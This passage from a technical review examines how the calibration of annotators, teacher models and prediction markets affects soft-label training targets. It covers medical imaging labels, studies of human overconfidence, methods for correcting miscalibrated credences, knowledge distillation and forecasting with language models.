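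Pham, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies*, replaced each uncertain label with a random number, between 0.55 and 0.85 in one version and between 0 and 0.3 in the other. Because a model learns the average of its targets, these ranges amount to credences of 0.70 and 0.15. Both versions scored better than the corresponding hard labels, and their averages over five conditions were almost equal (0.874 and 0.871). But the higher credence did better on atelectasis (0.818 against 0.781) and the lower one on consolidation (0.920 against 0.874), which fits Irvin and colleagues' explanation.

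Neither number came from a radiologist. Pham and colleagues chose the ranges by trial and acknowledge that their use of smoothing is "not clearly justified". The scores can't justify it either, because they depend only on how the network ranks patients. For each condition, a better-founded target would be the share of uncertain cases that a panel judges positive. Researchers were still choosing among the original treatments in 2025, for example in *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images*.

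### Whose credence it is, and whether anyone checks it

The datasets differ in ways that a column of numbers between 0 and 1 would conceal:

| Dataset | Whose credence | What it refers to | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10S | About six crowd workers per image | Each annotator's own first and second choices | The official label of the photograph |
| UNLI | Two or three crowd workers per pair | The hypothesis, given the premise | None |
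| *Always Tell Me The Odds*, added data | Several language models | The hypothesis, given the context | None |
| ClimateX | A team of IPCC authors | The claim, in light of the evidence | New research, for some claims |
| CheXpert | A radiologist, with a number from the curator | The medical finding | Radiologist panels, for 700 studies |

The datasets differ in how well their annotators' judgments can be checked. In CheXpert, the panels of radiologists looked at the same X-rays without the patients' histories, so a majority could make the same mistake, which a further scan would reveal. The radiologists could also answer "uncertain likely" or "uncertain unlikely", but Irvin and colleagues converted these answers to positive and negative. UNLI's annotations can't be checked against outcomes, because its sentences, such as one about a man with a microphone, don't describe any particular person.

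Little of this material is suitable for training language models on facts. CIFAR-10S and CheXpert consist of images. UNLI is by far the largest collection of human credences about text, but it covers what is plausible in everyday scenes rather than factual questions such as the age of a bridge. ClimateX and the cancer ratings provide about 9,100 expert judgments of real claims, but these come from only two fields and have no probabilities attached. Wang and colleagues also observe that most training resources still have hard labels and that the datasets with full distributions tend to be small. None of these text datasets pairs a person's stated probability for a factual claim with a later check of that claim, so a curator would have to collect both to find out how often claims marked 70% turn out true.

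## What happens when the annotators are overconfident

Few curators check whether claims their annotators mark at 90% turn out true 90% of the time. Psychologists have run this check on many groups of people, and the research was already extensive when Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) reviewed it. Most of the groups were overconfident, though by very different amounts.

### How overconfident people are

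Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements about international affairs were true. Most gave percentages, and some chose from a list of verbal terms:

| Official's answer | Share of statements that were true |
|---|---|
| 90% | 57% |
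| 10% | 32% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |

When officials answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They did know something, because the statements they rated as likelier were true more often. But their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have done better by being less certain about everything.

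The officials also leaned towards believing whatever statement they were shown. Friedman asked some of them for the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chances of the reverse. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110% instead of 100%. A curator could use the same method to detect inflated credences before anyone has checked the claims.

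Doctors make larger errors of this kind. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, gave 553 American clinicians descriptions of typical patients. For a 45-year-old woman with no risk factors and a positive mammogram, the median estimate of the chance of breast cancer was 50%, compared with 3–9% based on research evidence. For a patient with signs of pneumonia who had not yet had an X-ray, the median estimate of the chance of pneumonia was 80%, compared with 25–42% based on the evidence. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports that 414 doctors in Istanbul overestimated the probabilities in all six scenarios tested.

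People who make forecasts repeatedly tend to do better. Friedman cites the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world politics. When they gave an event a 95% chance, it happened about 85% of the time. A study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts even found them underconfident. American intelligence judgments about nuclear proliferation started out overconfident and improved over the years.

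Showing people their errors often helps. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) found that feedback on performance reduced overconfidence. In *Interpretation of results of PCR and B-D-glucan for the diagnosis of Pneumocystis*, 25 intensive-care doctors typically overestimated how common a type of pneumonia was by 16 percentage points before seeing the data and by 2 points afterwards. Friedman's officials who spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better).

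Feedback can also lower confidence in correct answers. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, 69 trainee doctors diagnosed 12 cases, and feedback did not improve their calibration overall. Those who received feedback were less confident than the others in their correct diagnoses, but about as confident in their wrong ones.

### Four kinds of miscalibration

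An annotator's probabilities can be wrong in several ways, and de Vries and Thierens take four from the psychological literature:

- Overprediction: the probabilities are too high.
- Underprediction: the probabilities are too low.
- Overextremity: the probabilities are too close to 0 or 1.
- Underextremity: the probabilities are too close to 0.5.

They class overprediction and overextremity as overconfidence, and the other two as underconfidence. Friedman's officials showed both forms of overconfidence. Their estimates of 90% and 10% were too extreme, and the error was larger at 90%.

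To add these errors to a dataset, de Vries and Thierens change each true probability p with the formula

stated probability = p + (β/ε) × sin(επp)

where the size of β sets the strength of the error. For overprediction and underprediction ε is 1, and for the two errors of extremity it is 2. The sign of β decides the direction. At a strength of 0.3, the highest they tested, the formula gives:

| True probability | Overprediction | Underprediction | Overextremity | Underextremity |
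|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

They apply the formula to the most likely answer for each item. When there are two possible answers, overprediction and overextremity therefore both raise confidence in that answer. Underprediction can make the other answer more likely, for example by lowering confidence in the first from 0.70 to 0.46.

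### Seventeen datasets with known probabilities

In de Vries and Thierens's simulation of two clouds of points, noisy soft labels did worse than clean hard labels beyond about 50 points. Accurate soft labels outperformed hard labels by more as one cloud became rarer, because each soft label carries some information about the rare cloud. With plenty of data, noisy soft labels also did worst relative to hard labels when one cloud was rare.

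That comparison put soft labels at a disadvantage because only they contained noise. It also left out systematic errors such as overprediction. A larger experiment addressed both problems, using 17 public datasets on subjects such as credit applications and wine quality.

Real datasets don't come with true probabilities, so de Vries and Thierens had to construct them. They trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on each dataset and treated its answers as the truth. They hid some input features, such as an applicant's income, and replaced them with 1,000 sets of plausible values. If the forest answered "yes" for 700 of the 1,000 versions of an item, the true probability of "yes" was 0.7 for anyone who couldn't see the hidden features. They made a low-uncertainty version of each dataset by hiding few features and a high-uncertainty version by hiding many.

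Next they distorted the probabilities by a random amount for each item. The hard-label methods trained on the answer with the highest distorted probability, so both kinds of method learned from the same flawed annotator. The main soft-label method copied each item once per answer and weighted each copy by that answer's probability, so a target of 0.94 became a "yes" with weight 0.94 and a "no" with weight 0.06. The strongest methods were ensembles, which train many classifiers on random samples of the data and average their outputs.

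On undistorted targets, the best soft-label ensemble beat the best hard-label ensemble with three of the four types of classifier De Vries and Thierens tried, and the two were about equal with the fourth. Under all four kinds of miscalibration, the soft-label ensembles still had the highest AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. De Vries and Thierens conclude that soft labels are usually worth using even when annotators are miscalibrated.

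### What AUC leaves out

AUC depends only on the order of a model's probabilities. Suppose 500 claims each have a 70% chance of being true and another 500 each have a 30% chance. One model reports these probabilities accurately, and another has learned from annotators who overpredict "true" at a strength of 0.3:

| Reported probabilities | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.210 |
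| 0.94 and 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.268 |
| 0.50 for every claim | 0.50 | 0.250 |

The inflated model ranks the claims as well as the accurate one, but its Brier score is worse than that of an uninformative model. Friedman's officials showed the same pattern. Overprediction should still leave a high AUC, because the formula moves 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 to 0.89, 0.94 and 0.99 without changing their order. Only the random variation in strength can change the order of the claims.

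De Vries and Thierens also measured the total variation distance between each model's probabilities and the undistorted ones. With two possible answers, this is the difference between the two probabilities assigned to the same answer, so 0.94 instead of 0.70 gives a distance of 0.24. The soft-label ensembles still did better than the hard-label ensembles on datasets with high uncertainty, but the two were about even on those with low uncertainty.

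In the low-uncertainty datasets, slight overprediction or overextremity brought the soft-label ensembles closer to the true probabilities. This may be because averaging many classifiers tends to make predictions underconfident, and mild exaggeration in the targets offsets that. Further distortion increased the distance from the true probabilities.

Soft targets can produce more accurate probabilities than hard labels while still teaching a model probabilities that are much too high, because rounding a credence up to 1 inflates it even more than the annotators' overprediction does. Hard labels are a stronger baseline for ranking accuracy.

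### Doctors' confidence about urinary infections

De Vries and Thierens also tested their methods on labels from real annotators, using UrinCheck, a dataset for predicting urinary tract infections in hospital patients from their age, sex and laboratory results. A diagnosis requires symptoms as well as a positive urine culture, so medical experts read the patients' records and decided whether each had had an infection. They rated their confidence from 5 to 10, and a "yes" with a rating of 8 became a target of 0.8. The experiment used 717 cultures.

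The best soft-label and hard-label ensembles ranked patients equally well by the experts' yes-or-no verdicts, but most of the soft-label methods produced probabilities much closer to the experts' stated confidence. De Vries and Thierens describe these probabilities as better calibrated with respect to the experts' confidence, which means the models copied the experts more closely. UrinCheck has no independent check of the diagnoses, so nobody knows whether the experts were right in 80% of the cases they rated 8.

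Annotators' stated confidence may be too high. Morgan and colleagues asked clinicians about a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating. After a positive culture, the clinicians' median estimate of the chance of an infection was 80%, while the evidence puts it at no more than 8.3%. Most of the error came from their median estimate before the test, which was 20% when it should have been at most 1%. They typically gave the culture about the right weight as evidence.

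The UrinCheck experts had more information, because they could read the whole record after the event, so their errors may well have been smaller. The labelling procedure also affected their confidence. An expert who gave a rating of 6 or below discussed the case with a colleague until the two agreed, and every final rating was at least 6. So no target lies between 0.4 and 0.6, even if some cases were close to 50-50. Friedman cites research in which discussion made groups of like-minded people more extreme, and that could have happened here too.

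### When confidence is the only evidence for the other answer

Overconfidence does more damage when a dataset contains examples of only one answer. A shop, for instance, has data about its own customers but not about its rivals'. Positive-confidence learning handles this by giving each positive example a confidence r, the probability that an item with these features is positive. The classifier then minimises

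loss = Σ [loss if positive + ((1 − r)/r) × loss if negative]

An example with a confidence of 0.70 counts as one positive item and 0.43 of a negative one. If the annotator inflates 0.70 to 0.94, the example still counts as one positive item but only 0.06 of a negative one. The classifier gets all its information about negative items from the annotators' doubt, so overconfidence removes most of that information.

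Shinoda, Kaji and Sugiyama (2020), in *Binary Classification from Positive Data with Skewed Confidence*, tested this on small pictures of clothes, with T-shirts as the positive class. A separate network supplied the confidence. To skew it, they removed 90% of the negative pictures from that network's training data, much like an annotator who has seen few examples of the other answer. These are some of the resulting accuracies:

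| Negative class | Accurate confidence | Skewed confidence | Skewed, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pullover | 96.3% | 50.0% | 84.3% |
| Shirt | 81.8% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Trouser | 95.6% | 65.3% | 91.7% |
| Sneaker | 97.5% | 97.7% | 98.9% |

A classifier that calls everything a T-shirt gets 50% accuracy. Skewed confidence did little harm when the two classes looked very different, as T-shirts and sneakers do.

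The same thing happened with human experts. Three of them watched recordings of people in a driving simulator and rated each driver's sleepiness every minute. Shinoda and colleagues turned these ratings into confidence that the driver was alert. A classifier trained on heartbeat data from alert periods then labelled every test sample "alert". Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the experts missed signs of drowsiness because tired faces change differently from one driver to another.

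Their correction raises every confidence to a power k. The curator estimates roughly what share of positive items a good classifier would get wrong, then picks the k that reproduces that share. In their simplest experiments, the correction helped even when this estimate was wrong by half. The curator does need some outside knowledge, though, because it may be impossible to tell from the positive examples alone whether the confidence is skewed. Watanabe and Matsui (2022), in *Classification from Positive and Biased Negative Data with Skewed Labeled Posterior Probability*, adapt this kind of correction to datasets that also contain an unrepresentative sample of negative items.

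Raising every probability to the same power k can correct only certain patterns of error. With k = 6, a probability overestimated at 0.94 becomes 0.69, close to the true 0.70, but one overestimated at 0.54 becomes 0.02, far below the true 0.30.

### Correcting annotators by their agreement

When outcomes are unavailable, a curator can compare annotators with one another. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this with Bayes' rule. Suppose an annotator choosing among four stances is 90% sure that a tweet is against vaccination. The method first combines the 90% with an equal prior for each stance, which gives 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. It then adjusts the odds by how closely the annotator's use of the label matches that of colleagues. If the annotator chooses "against" for 80% of the tweets that a colleague labeled "against" and for 20% of the rest, the odds are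 multiplied by four, and the final credence is 92%. If the annotator's choices are unrelated to those of colleagues, the credence stays at 75%.

On tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, this correction improved a classifier slightly, raising its F1 score from 74.5 to 75.2 out of 100 and lowering its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.106 to 0.099. On a smaller dataset of fact-checks sorted into ten topics, the F1 score fell from 71.1 to 70.4 and the ECE rose from 0.096 to 0.118. Wu and colleagues attribute the worse results to the limited overlap between annotators, which makes agreement hard to estimate across so many topics and levels of confidence.

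Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection*, tested the method with even less overlap. Six students judged whether posts about the war in Ukraine repeated known misinformation, and no post had more than two annotators. Cook and colleagues also tried an alternative called EffiARA, which leaves each annotator's stated confidence alone but gives more weight to reliable annotators. They measured reliability by how often annotators agreed with others, and with their own earlier answers after a two-week break. These are the results for two language models, with F1 scores from 0 to 1:

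| Training targets | F1, BERT | ECE, BERT | F1, Llama | ECE, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.691 | 0.071 | 0.730 | 0.093 |
| Corrected by agreement | 0.627 | 0.116 | 0.638 | 0.124 |
| Weighted by reliability | 0.740 | 0.077 | 0.756 | 0.092 |

Correcting by agreement was clearly harmful here. The benefit of weighting is less certain. The six annotators' weights ranged only from 0.96 to 1.04, which seems too narrow to explain a five-point gain, and the F1 scores varied by about 0.06 between test runs. The gain over ordinary hard labels was statistically significant for BERT but not for Llama.

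Neither method can detect an error that all the annotators share, and reweighting their answers doesn't remove it. Wu and colleagues' correction could even raise the credence in a shared error, because it treats agreement as evidence of reliability. They acknowledge that the method is vulnerable when poor annotators agree. Their test sets could not reveal the problem, because they contained only items that annotators had labelled confidently and, where there was more than one annotator, unanimously.

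The rating scale can also introduce error. Wu and colleagues had annotators rate their confidence in the tweets from 1 to 5, then converted 5 to 100%, 4 to 90% and so on down to 60%. They chose this conversion because it gave the best classification results, and did not check whether annotators who answered 5 were always right.

### Correcting annotators with outcomes

If the curator can look up the answers to some claims, a correction can target the annotators' actual errors. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, describe a standard formula for this, which stretches or shrinks the log-odds and then shifts them:

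log(new odds) = γ × log(stated odds) + τ

A γ below 1 corrects overextremity by pulling probabilities towards the middle, and a negative τ corrects overprediction by lowering all of them. For Friedman's officials, the two points in the survey (90% should have been 57%, and 10% should have been 32%) give γ = 0.24 and τ = −0.24. With these values, a stated 99% becomes 70% and a stated 70% becomes 49%. The correction keeps the claims in the same order, so it preserves whatever the officials knew about which were more likely.

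A curator can detect severe overconfidence by checking relatively few claims. If 57 of 100 claims marked at 90% turn out to be true, the standard error of that share is about five percentage points, much smaller than the 33-point gap. Detecting small errors takes far more checking, and so does estimating a separate correction for each annotator and subject.

Separate corrections may well be necessary. Han and Budescu studied forecasts for the European Central Bank, in which economists spread probability over ranges of inflation, growth and unemployment. Once the results were known, they used a version of the formula with γ alone to calculate which γ would have given each forecast the best score. For inflation in 2001, the best γ was 0.62 for one economist, whose forecast had been too extreme, and 3.91 for another, whose forecast had been too cautious. Across all forecasts, the median was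 0.91 for inflation, 1.05 for growth and 0.73 for unemployment. The best γ for a single forecast partly reflects luck, so the real differences between economists are probably smaller than these examples suggest.

The right correction also depends on whether the curator applies it to individual answers or to their average. Han and Budescu cite a tournament with more than 2,000 forecasters in which the combined forecasts usually had to be made more extreme, with γ above 1. Averaging pulls probabilities towards the middle, so a group of overconfident people can produce an average that is too cautious. A correction fitted to individuals could then make that average even more cautious.

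Correcting for overconfidence this way assumes that the claims the curator can check resemble the rest. Annotators might be well calibrated on dates that anyone can look up but badly overconfident about the causes of a war. A correction fitted to the dates would leave the overconfidence about causes in place, even though the credences would appear to have been checked.

### Paying annotators for accuracy

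A curator can also try to prevent overconfidence by paying annotators according to a proper scoring rule. Suppose annotators earn one dollar per claim, minus the squared error of their stated probability. Exaggerating then lowers their expected earnings, but a small exaggeration lowers them very little. Someone who believes a claim is 70% likely to be true loses only one cent on average by reporting 80%.

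Paying annotators by a scoring rule removes a reason to misreport their beliefs but doesn't make those beliefs accurate. The officials in Friedman's study work in a field with strong incentives to judge uncertainty well, yet they were about as overconfident as 775 people recruited online to take the same survey. Those incentives were not payments for each answer, so this is only indirect evidence about whether scoring rules reduce overconfidence.

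The larger benefit of scoring may be the feedback, because annotators who see their scores learn how often their confident answers were wrong. However, *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* notes that overconfidence persists even where frequent feedback should correct it. Scoring also requires known outcomes. If the curator scores annotators against a majority vote instead, they earn the most by predicting what the majority will say, including its mistakes.

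## Targets taken from teacher models and from markets

A curator who can't collect enough probabilities from people can take them from another predictor. In distillation, that predictor is a teacher model, whose outputs serve as targets for a smaller student model. For questions about future events, the predictor can be a market in which people bet on the result.

### How much overconfidence a student inherits

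In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) used a badly overconfident teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, which is an open language model with seven billion parameters. The student was a text classifier with 86 million parameters. Both answered algebra word problems from the AQuA-RAT dataset. Each problem has five answer options, so guessing gives 20% accuracy.

One student model learned from the teacher's ordinary output probabilities. Another learned from the outputs of a probe, a small network that takes the teacher's hidden states (its internal activations) as input and predicts which option is correct.

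| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% | 29.8 |
| Student of the teacher's outputs | 48% | 26.6% | 21.4 |
| Probe | 52% | 50.3% | 1.7 |
| Student of the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% | 6.1 |

The student trained on the teacher's outputs had a gap more than two-thirds as large as the teacher's. The student was less confident than the teacher, probably because a small model can't tell as many problems apart. If the teacher puts 75% on option A for one problem and 75% on option C for another that the student can't distinguish from it, the student learns to split its probability between A and C.

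The student's overconfidence may not come only from the teacher. The correct answers had a weight of 0.3 in the training loss, and a network that memorises hard labels can become overconfident without a teacher. The gap in the table is a coarse measure, equivalent to an expected calibration error (ECE) with a single bin. It also comes from only one dataset.

Brown and Russell attribute the probe's better calibration to uncertainty that the teacher's hidden states contain but its output loses. However, the probe also trained on the correct answers, so part of the improvement may come from those. The probe then supplied the student's targets for the same problems it had trained on, where it was probably more confident than on the new problems in the table. That could explain why the student's gap was larger than the probe's.

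Neither set of targets did much for accuracy. A student that trained only on the correct answers reached 29.3%.

### Softening the teacher's probabilities

The simplest remedy is to make the teacher less confident before the student trains on its outputs. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) does this with temperature scaling, dividing all the teacher's logits by 1.5. With two possible answers, this turns 99% into 96% and 95% into 88%. The order of the answers stays the same, so the teacher's accuracy doesn't change.

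Ordinary distillation often uses a temperature too, but the temperature divides the logits of both teacher and student, so a student that matches the teacher's softened outputs also matches its original ones, including their overconfidence. Softening only the teacher's outputs trains the student to produce the softened outputs themselves.

Kim and colleagues report the calibration of two teacher–student pairs, trained on photographs in a hundred classes. Adding together the overconfident and underconfident errors they list gives these figures:

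| Teacher and student | Teacher's outputs | Teacher's ECE | Student's ECE | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32x4, ShuffleNetV1 | Unchanged | 0.093 | 0.169 | 72.7% |
| ResNet32x4, ShuffleNetV1 | Softened | 0.029 | 0.087 | 73.7% |
| WRN-40-2, WRN-16-2 | Unchanged | 0.112 | 0.111 | 75.3% |
| WRN-40-2, WRN-16-2 | Softened | 0.030 | 0.036 | 75.9% |

Softening the teacher cut the student's calibration error by about half in the first pair and by two-thirds in the second. It also improved accuracy slightly. On ImageNet, accuracy rose more for one small network, which reached 68.9% with hard labels alone, 68.6% with an overconfident teacher and 71.6% with the same teacher softened.

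The softened ResNet32x4 teacher was slightly underconfident on balance, yet its student was still overconfident. Kim and colleagues point out that the student also trains on hard labels, which are as overconfident as a target can be. These had a weight of 0.1. Suppose the student memorises a photograph for which the right credence is 0.70, and the hard label names that answer. If the teacher reports 0.70, the combined target is

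0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.73

For the combined target to be 0.70, the teacher would have to output 0.67, so a slightly underconfident teacher can offset the effect of the hard labels.

Kim and colleagues used a temperature of 1.5 for every teacher, rather than fitting it to each one. This works for teachers that are overconfident by roughly the amount that 1.5 corrects, but it would make an underconfident teacher even less confident.

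### Calibrated teachers with miscalibrated students

In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) trained the same small network on the outputs of four teachers. For the photographs in a hundred classes, they used no hard labels, so the teacher supplied every target.

The study compared ordinary distillation with mixup distillation, in which the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities on blends of two photographs. In the table, a positive gap means the teacher's average confidence was higher than its accuracy.

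| Teacher | Teacher's gap in points | Teacher's ECE | Student's ECE, ordinary | Student's ECE, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | −0.3 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| ViT-B/16 | +1.2 | 0.017 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| ResNet152V2 | +6.2 | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.050 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | −2.9 | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.036 |

All the students were much better calibrated than the same network trained on hard labels, which had an ECE of 0.142. But the student of the best-calibrated teacher had eight times its teacher's calibration error under ordinary distillation, and four times with mixup. The underconfident teacher, ConvNeXt-Tiny, produced an underconfident student.

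Mixup reduced the error for three of the four teachers. Medina and colleagues found that the teachers, which had never trained on blends, gave unreliable probabilities for evenly blended photographs. They conclude that training on blends makes the student's probabilities change more gradually than the teacher's between one photograph and another.

The benefit was less consistent on ImageNet, where hard labels had a small weight in the loss. ResNet152V2's student had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than its teacher (0.038 versus 0.080), but ConvNeXt-Tiny's student had a higher one (0.194 versus 0.152).

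The extra error likely arises because the teacher's calibration is measured on new photographs, while its targets are for photographs it was trained on. The teacher rarely gets those wrong, so its high confidence on them is justified. A student that learns to be equally confident will be overconfident on new photographs.

A teacher's errors can also cancel at each level of confidence but not in the groups its student can distinguish. Here is an invented teacher that judged 200 claims:

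| | History | Chemistry | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher reports 90% | 76 of 80 true | 14 of 20 true | 90 of 100 true |
| Teacher reports 50% | 14 of 20 true | 36 of 80 true | 50 of 100 true |
| Average target | 82% | 58% | 70% |
| Share that is true | 90% | 50% | 70% |

The teacher is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the student can recognise the subject of a claim but not the details the teacher uses to choose between 90% and 50%. It learns the average target for each subject, so it reports 82% for history, where 90% of the claims are true, and 58% for chemistry, where 50% are true. The student's ECE is 0.08, even though it has copied the teacher as well as it can.

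Copying a teacher's probability raises a different problem when it describes the model's own chance of success, because the student's chance may differ. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) discusses this for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps. Suppose a teacher fixes 80% of software faults once it has found the right file, and reports 80% at that point. A weaker student might fix only 50% from the same position, so a copied report of 80% would be 30 points too high. Small differences in behaviour also accumulate over a long task, so the student ends up in situations the teacher rarely met.

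Training on the student's own attempts might help, because the teacher then supplies targets for the situations the student reaches. But Lin and colleagues found no study in their survey that checked whether students' confidence in completing whole tasks was calibrated.

### Adding doubt where the teacher is wrong

Temperature scaling softens every output in the same way. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, instead try to add doubt to difficult examples. They fine-tune the teacher with a loss that rewards spread-out probabilities when it gives the correct answer a low probability. If the teacher's top answer is still wrong, they move some of its probability to the correct answer before training the student. The amount is the smaller of

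0.5 × probability of the wrong answer

0.7 × (probability of the wrong answer − probability of the correct answer)

If the teacher gives 0.80 to the wrong answer and 0.10 to the correct one, the two quantities are 0.40 and 0.49, so 0.40 moves from the wrong answer to the correct one. The student's target becomes 0.40 for the wrong answer and 0.50 for the correct one. The other answers keep their probabilities.

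The researchers tested this on five tasks that sort short texts into between 4 and 150 classes. A small student's average accuracy rose from 88.2% with ordinary distillation to 92.5%. They also describe the students as better calibrated, but their figures do not support this for predictions as a whole.

The claim rests largely on an ECE that counts only wrong predictions. Accuracy on those predictions is zero, so this measure equals the model's average confidence when it is wrong, and any method that lowers confidence everywhere will improve it. On questions from bank customers, it was 0.277 for the new method and at least 0.747 for three rival methods. The ECE over all predictions was 0.359 for the new method and at most 0.076 for the rivals, and the new method had the worst overall ECE on all five tasks.

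The students had become heavily underconfident, which the researchers acknowledge and consider safer than overconfidence. Their confidence was still useful for ranking predictions. On the bank questions, a randomly chosen correct prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 92% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary distillation. A curator could keep the better ranking and use held-out outcomes to raise the confidence.

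### Prices as credences

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Because people set these prices before the outcomes are known, a curator can later check how well calibrated they were, which isn't possible with the text datasets of human credences.

Market prices also help when there are too few usable outcomes to train on, because they are available for events that haven't happened yet. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that past events make poor training questions if the model has already read about them, because it can recall the result instead of forecasting it.

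Sometimes the curator has to calculate the probability from another kind of price. Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026), in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, did this for company takeovers. After a bidder announces an offer, the shares of the company it wants to buy usually trade somewhere between the offer and the price they would fall to if the deal collapsed. Ignoring the cost of waiting for payment, the implied probability of a good outcome for shareholders is

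(share price − price after a collapse) / (offer − price after a collapse)

With an offer of $50, a share price of $42 and a price after a collapse of $30, this gives (42 − 30)/(50 − 30) = 0.60. Nobody can observe the price after a collapse in advance, so Jajal and colleagues estimate it from the shares' average price before the announcement and later movements in the wider market. If the estimate were $35 instead of $30, the result would be 0.47. The credence therefore depends on the curator's assumptions as well as the traders' beliefs.

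### Mixing the price with the outcome

Jajal and colleagues were concerned that hard labels would make a model overconfident, especially about deals that were still far from completion. They trained GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on a mixture of market probability and outcome:

target = α × market probability + (1 − α) × outcome

The weight α is 0.3 when the bidder announces the deal and falls smoothly to zero as the deal nears its end. For a newly announced deal with a market probability of 0.60, the target is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.88 if the outcome is good and 0.18 if it is bad.

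If the market's estimate of 60% is right, these targets average 0.60. If 80% of such deals end well, the targets average 0.74, so the model is trained with 30% of the market's 20-point error. The falling weight makes sense because outcomes are noisiest early on. The variance of a single outcome is 0.21 when the chance of success is 70%, but 0.02 when it is 98%.

The targets partly reflect information from after the forecast. The market probability comes from seven days later, to give traders time to absorb the news. The share price also gives only a combined probability for the two good outcomes, completion on the announced terms and a higher bid, so another language model, given the actual outcome, divides that probability between them.

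The researchers trained on 1,244 deals and tested on 404 later ones. They used a balanced Brier score, which gives good and bad outcomes equal total weight even though bad ones are much rarer. Lower values are better in every column.

| Forecaster | Balanced Brier score | Miscalibration | Failure to separate outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market, recalibrated on past outcomes | 0.199 | 0.016 | 0.183 |
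| GPT-4o, before fine-tuning | 0.201 | 0.089 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o, trained on outcomes | 0.181 | 0.081 | 0.100 |
| GPT-4o, trained on the mixture | 0.151 | 0.039 | 0.112 |

Training on the mixture instead of on outcomes alone halved the model's miscalibration but made it slightly worse at separating good deals from bad ones. Removing the market probability from the targets raised the overall score about as much as discarding half the training deals, which raised it to 0.177.

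The balanced weights make these results harder to interpret. About 86% of the deals succeeded, so a forecast of 86% for every deal would be calibrated in the ordinary sense. Its balanced Brier score would be 0.380, much worse than the 0.250 for a forecast of 50%. The balanced score therefore favors lower probabilities of success, which may explain some of the mixture's advantage. Jajal and colleagues did not train a model on market probabilities alone, so their results can't show whether the outcomes were necessary.

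### Training on prices alone

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small language models on current prices from Polymarket, a large prediction market. Each model read a question and a summary of the news, then wrote a probability, and received a higher reward the closer that probability was to the price. The last 128 of the 512 questions formed the test set.

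| Model | Cross-entropy before training | Cross-entropy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.661 | 0.415 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.975 | 0.305 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.995 | 0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | not trained |

After training, all three small models beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from Anthropic. But the scores compare forecasts with market prices rather than outcomes, so they show that the small models learned to predict prices. That is evidence of good forecasting only to the extent that the prices were accurate.

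The models' size made little difference after training, and Levy suggests that the news summaries had become the limit on performance. One summary wrongly implied that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had already broken down, as the market's rules defined it. The model's estimate was 100%, while the market price was below 1%.

A summary can also contain the price itself, which the model can then copy. In a note from October 2026, Levy reports that 8 of 1,024 summaries contained the exact price or a number close to it. That is too few to explain the advantage over Claude.

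Levy also tested why prices might work better than outcomes, using arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treating each answer as a probability. Levy rewarded one version of a small model for getting close to the answer. For a second version, the reward was based on a simulated coin flip weighted by the answer, so if the answer was 40, the target was 100 with a probability of 40% and 0 otherwise. Levy rewarded a third version only for using the right format.

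After 512 problems, the first model gave the exact answer about 75% of the time, the coin-flip model about 65% and the format-only model about 67.5%. The coin flips taught the coin-flip model nothing useful and probably did some harm. In theory both kinds of target have the same best answer, but 512 coin flips were too noisy for the model to learn it.

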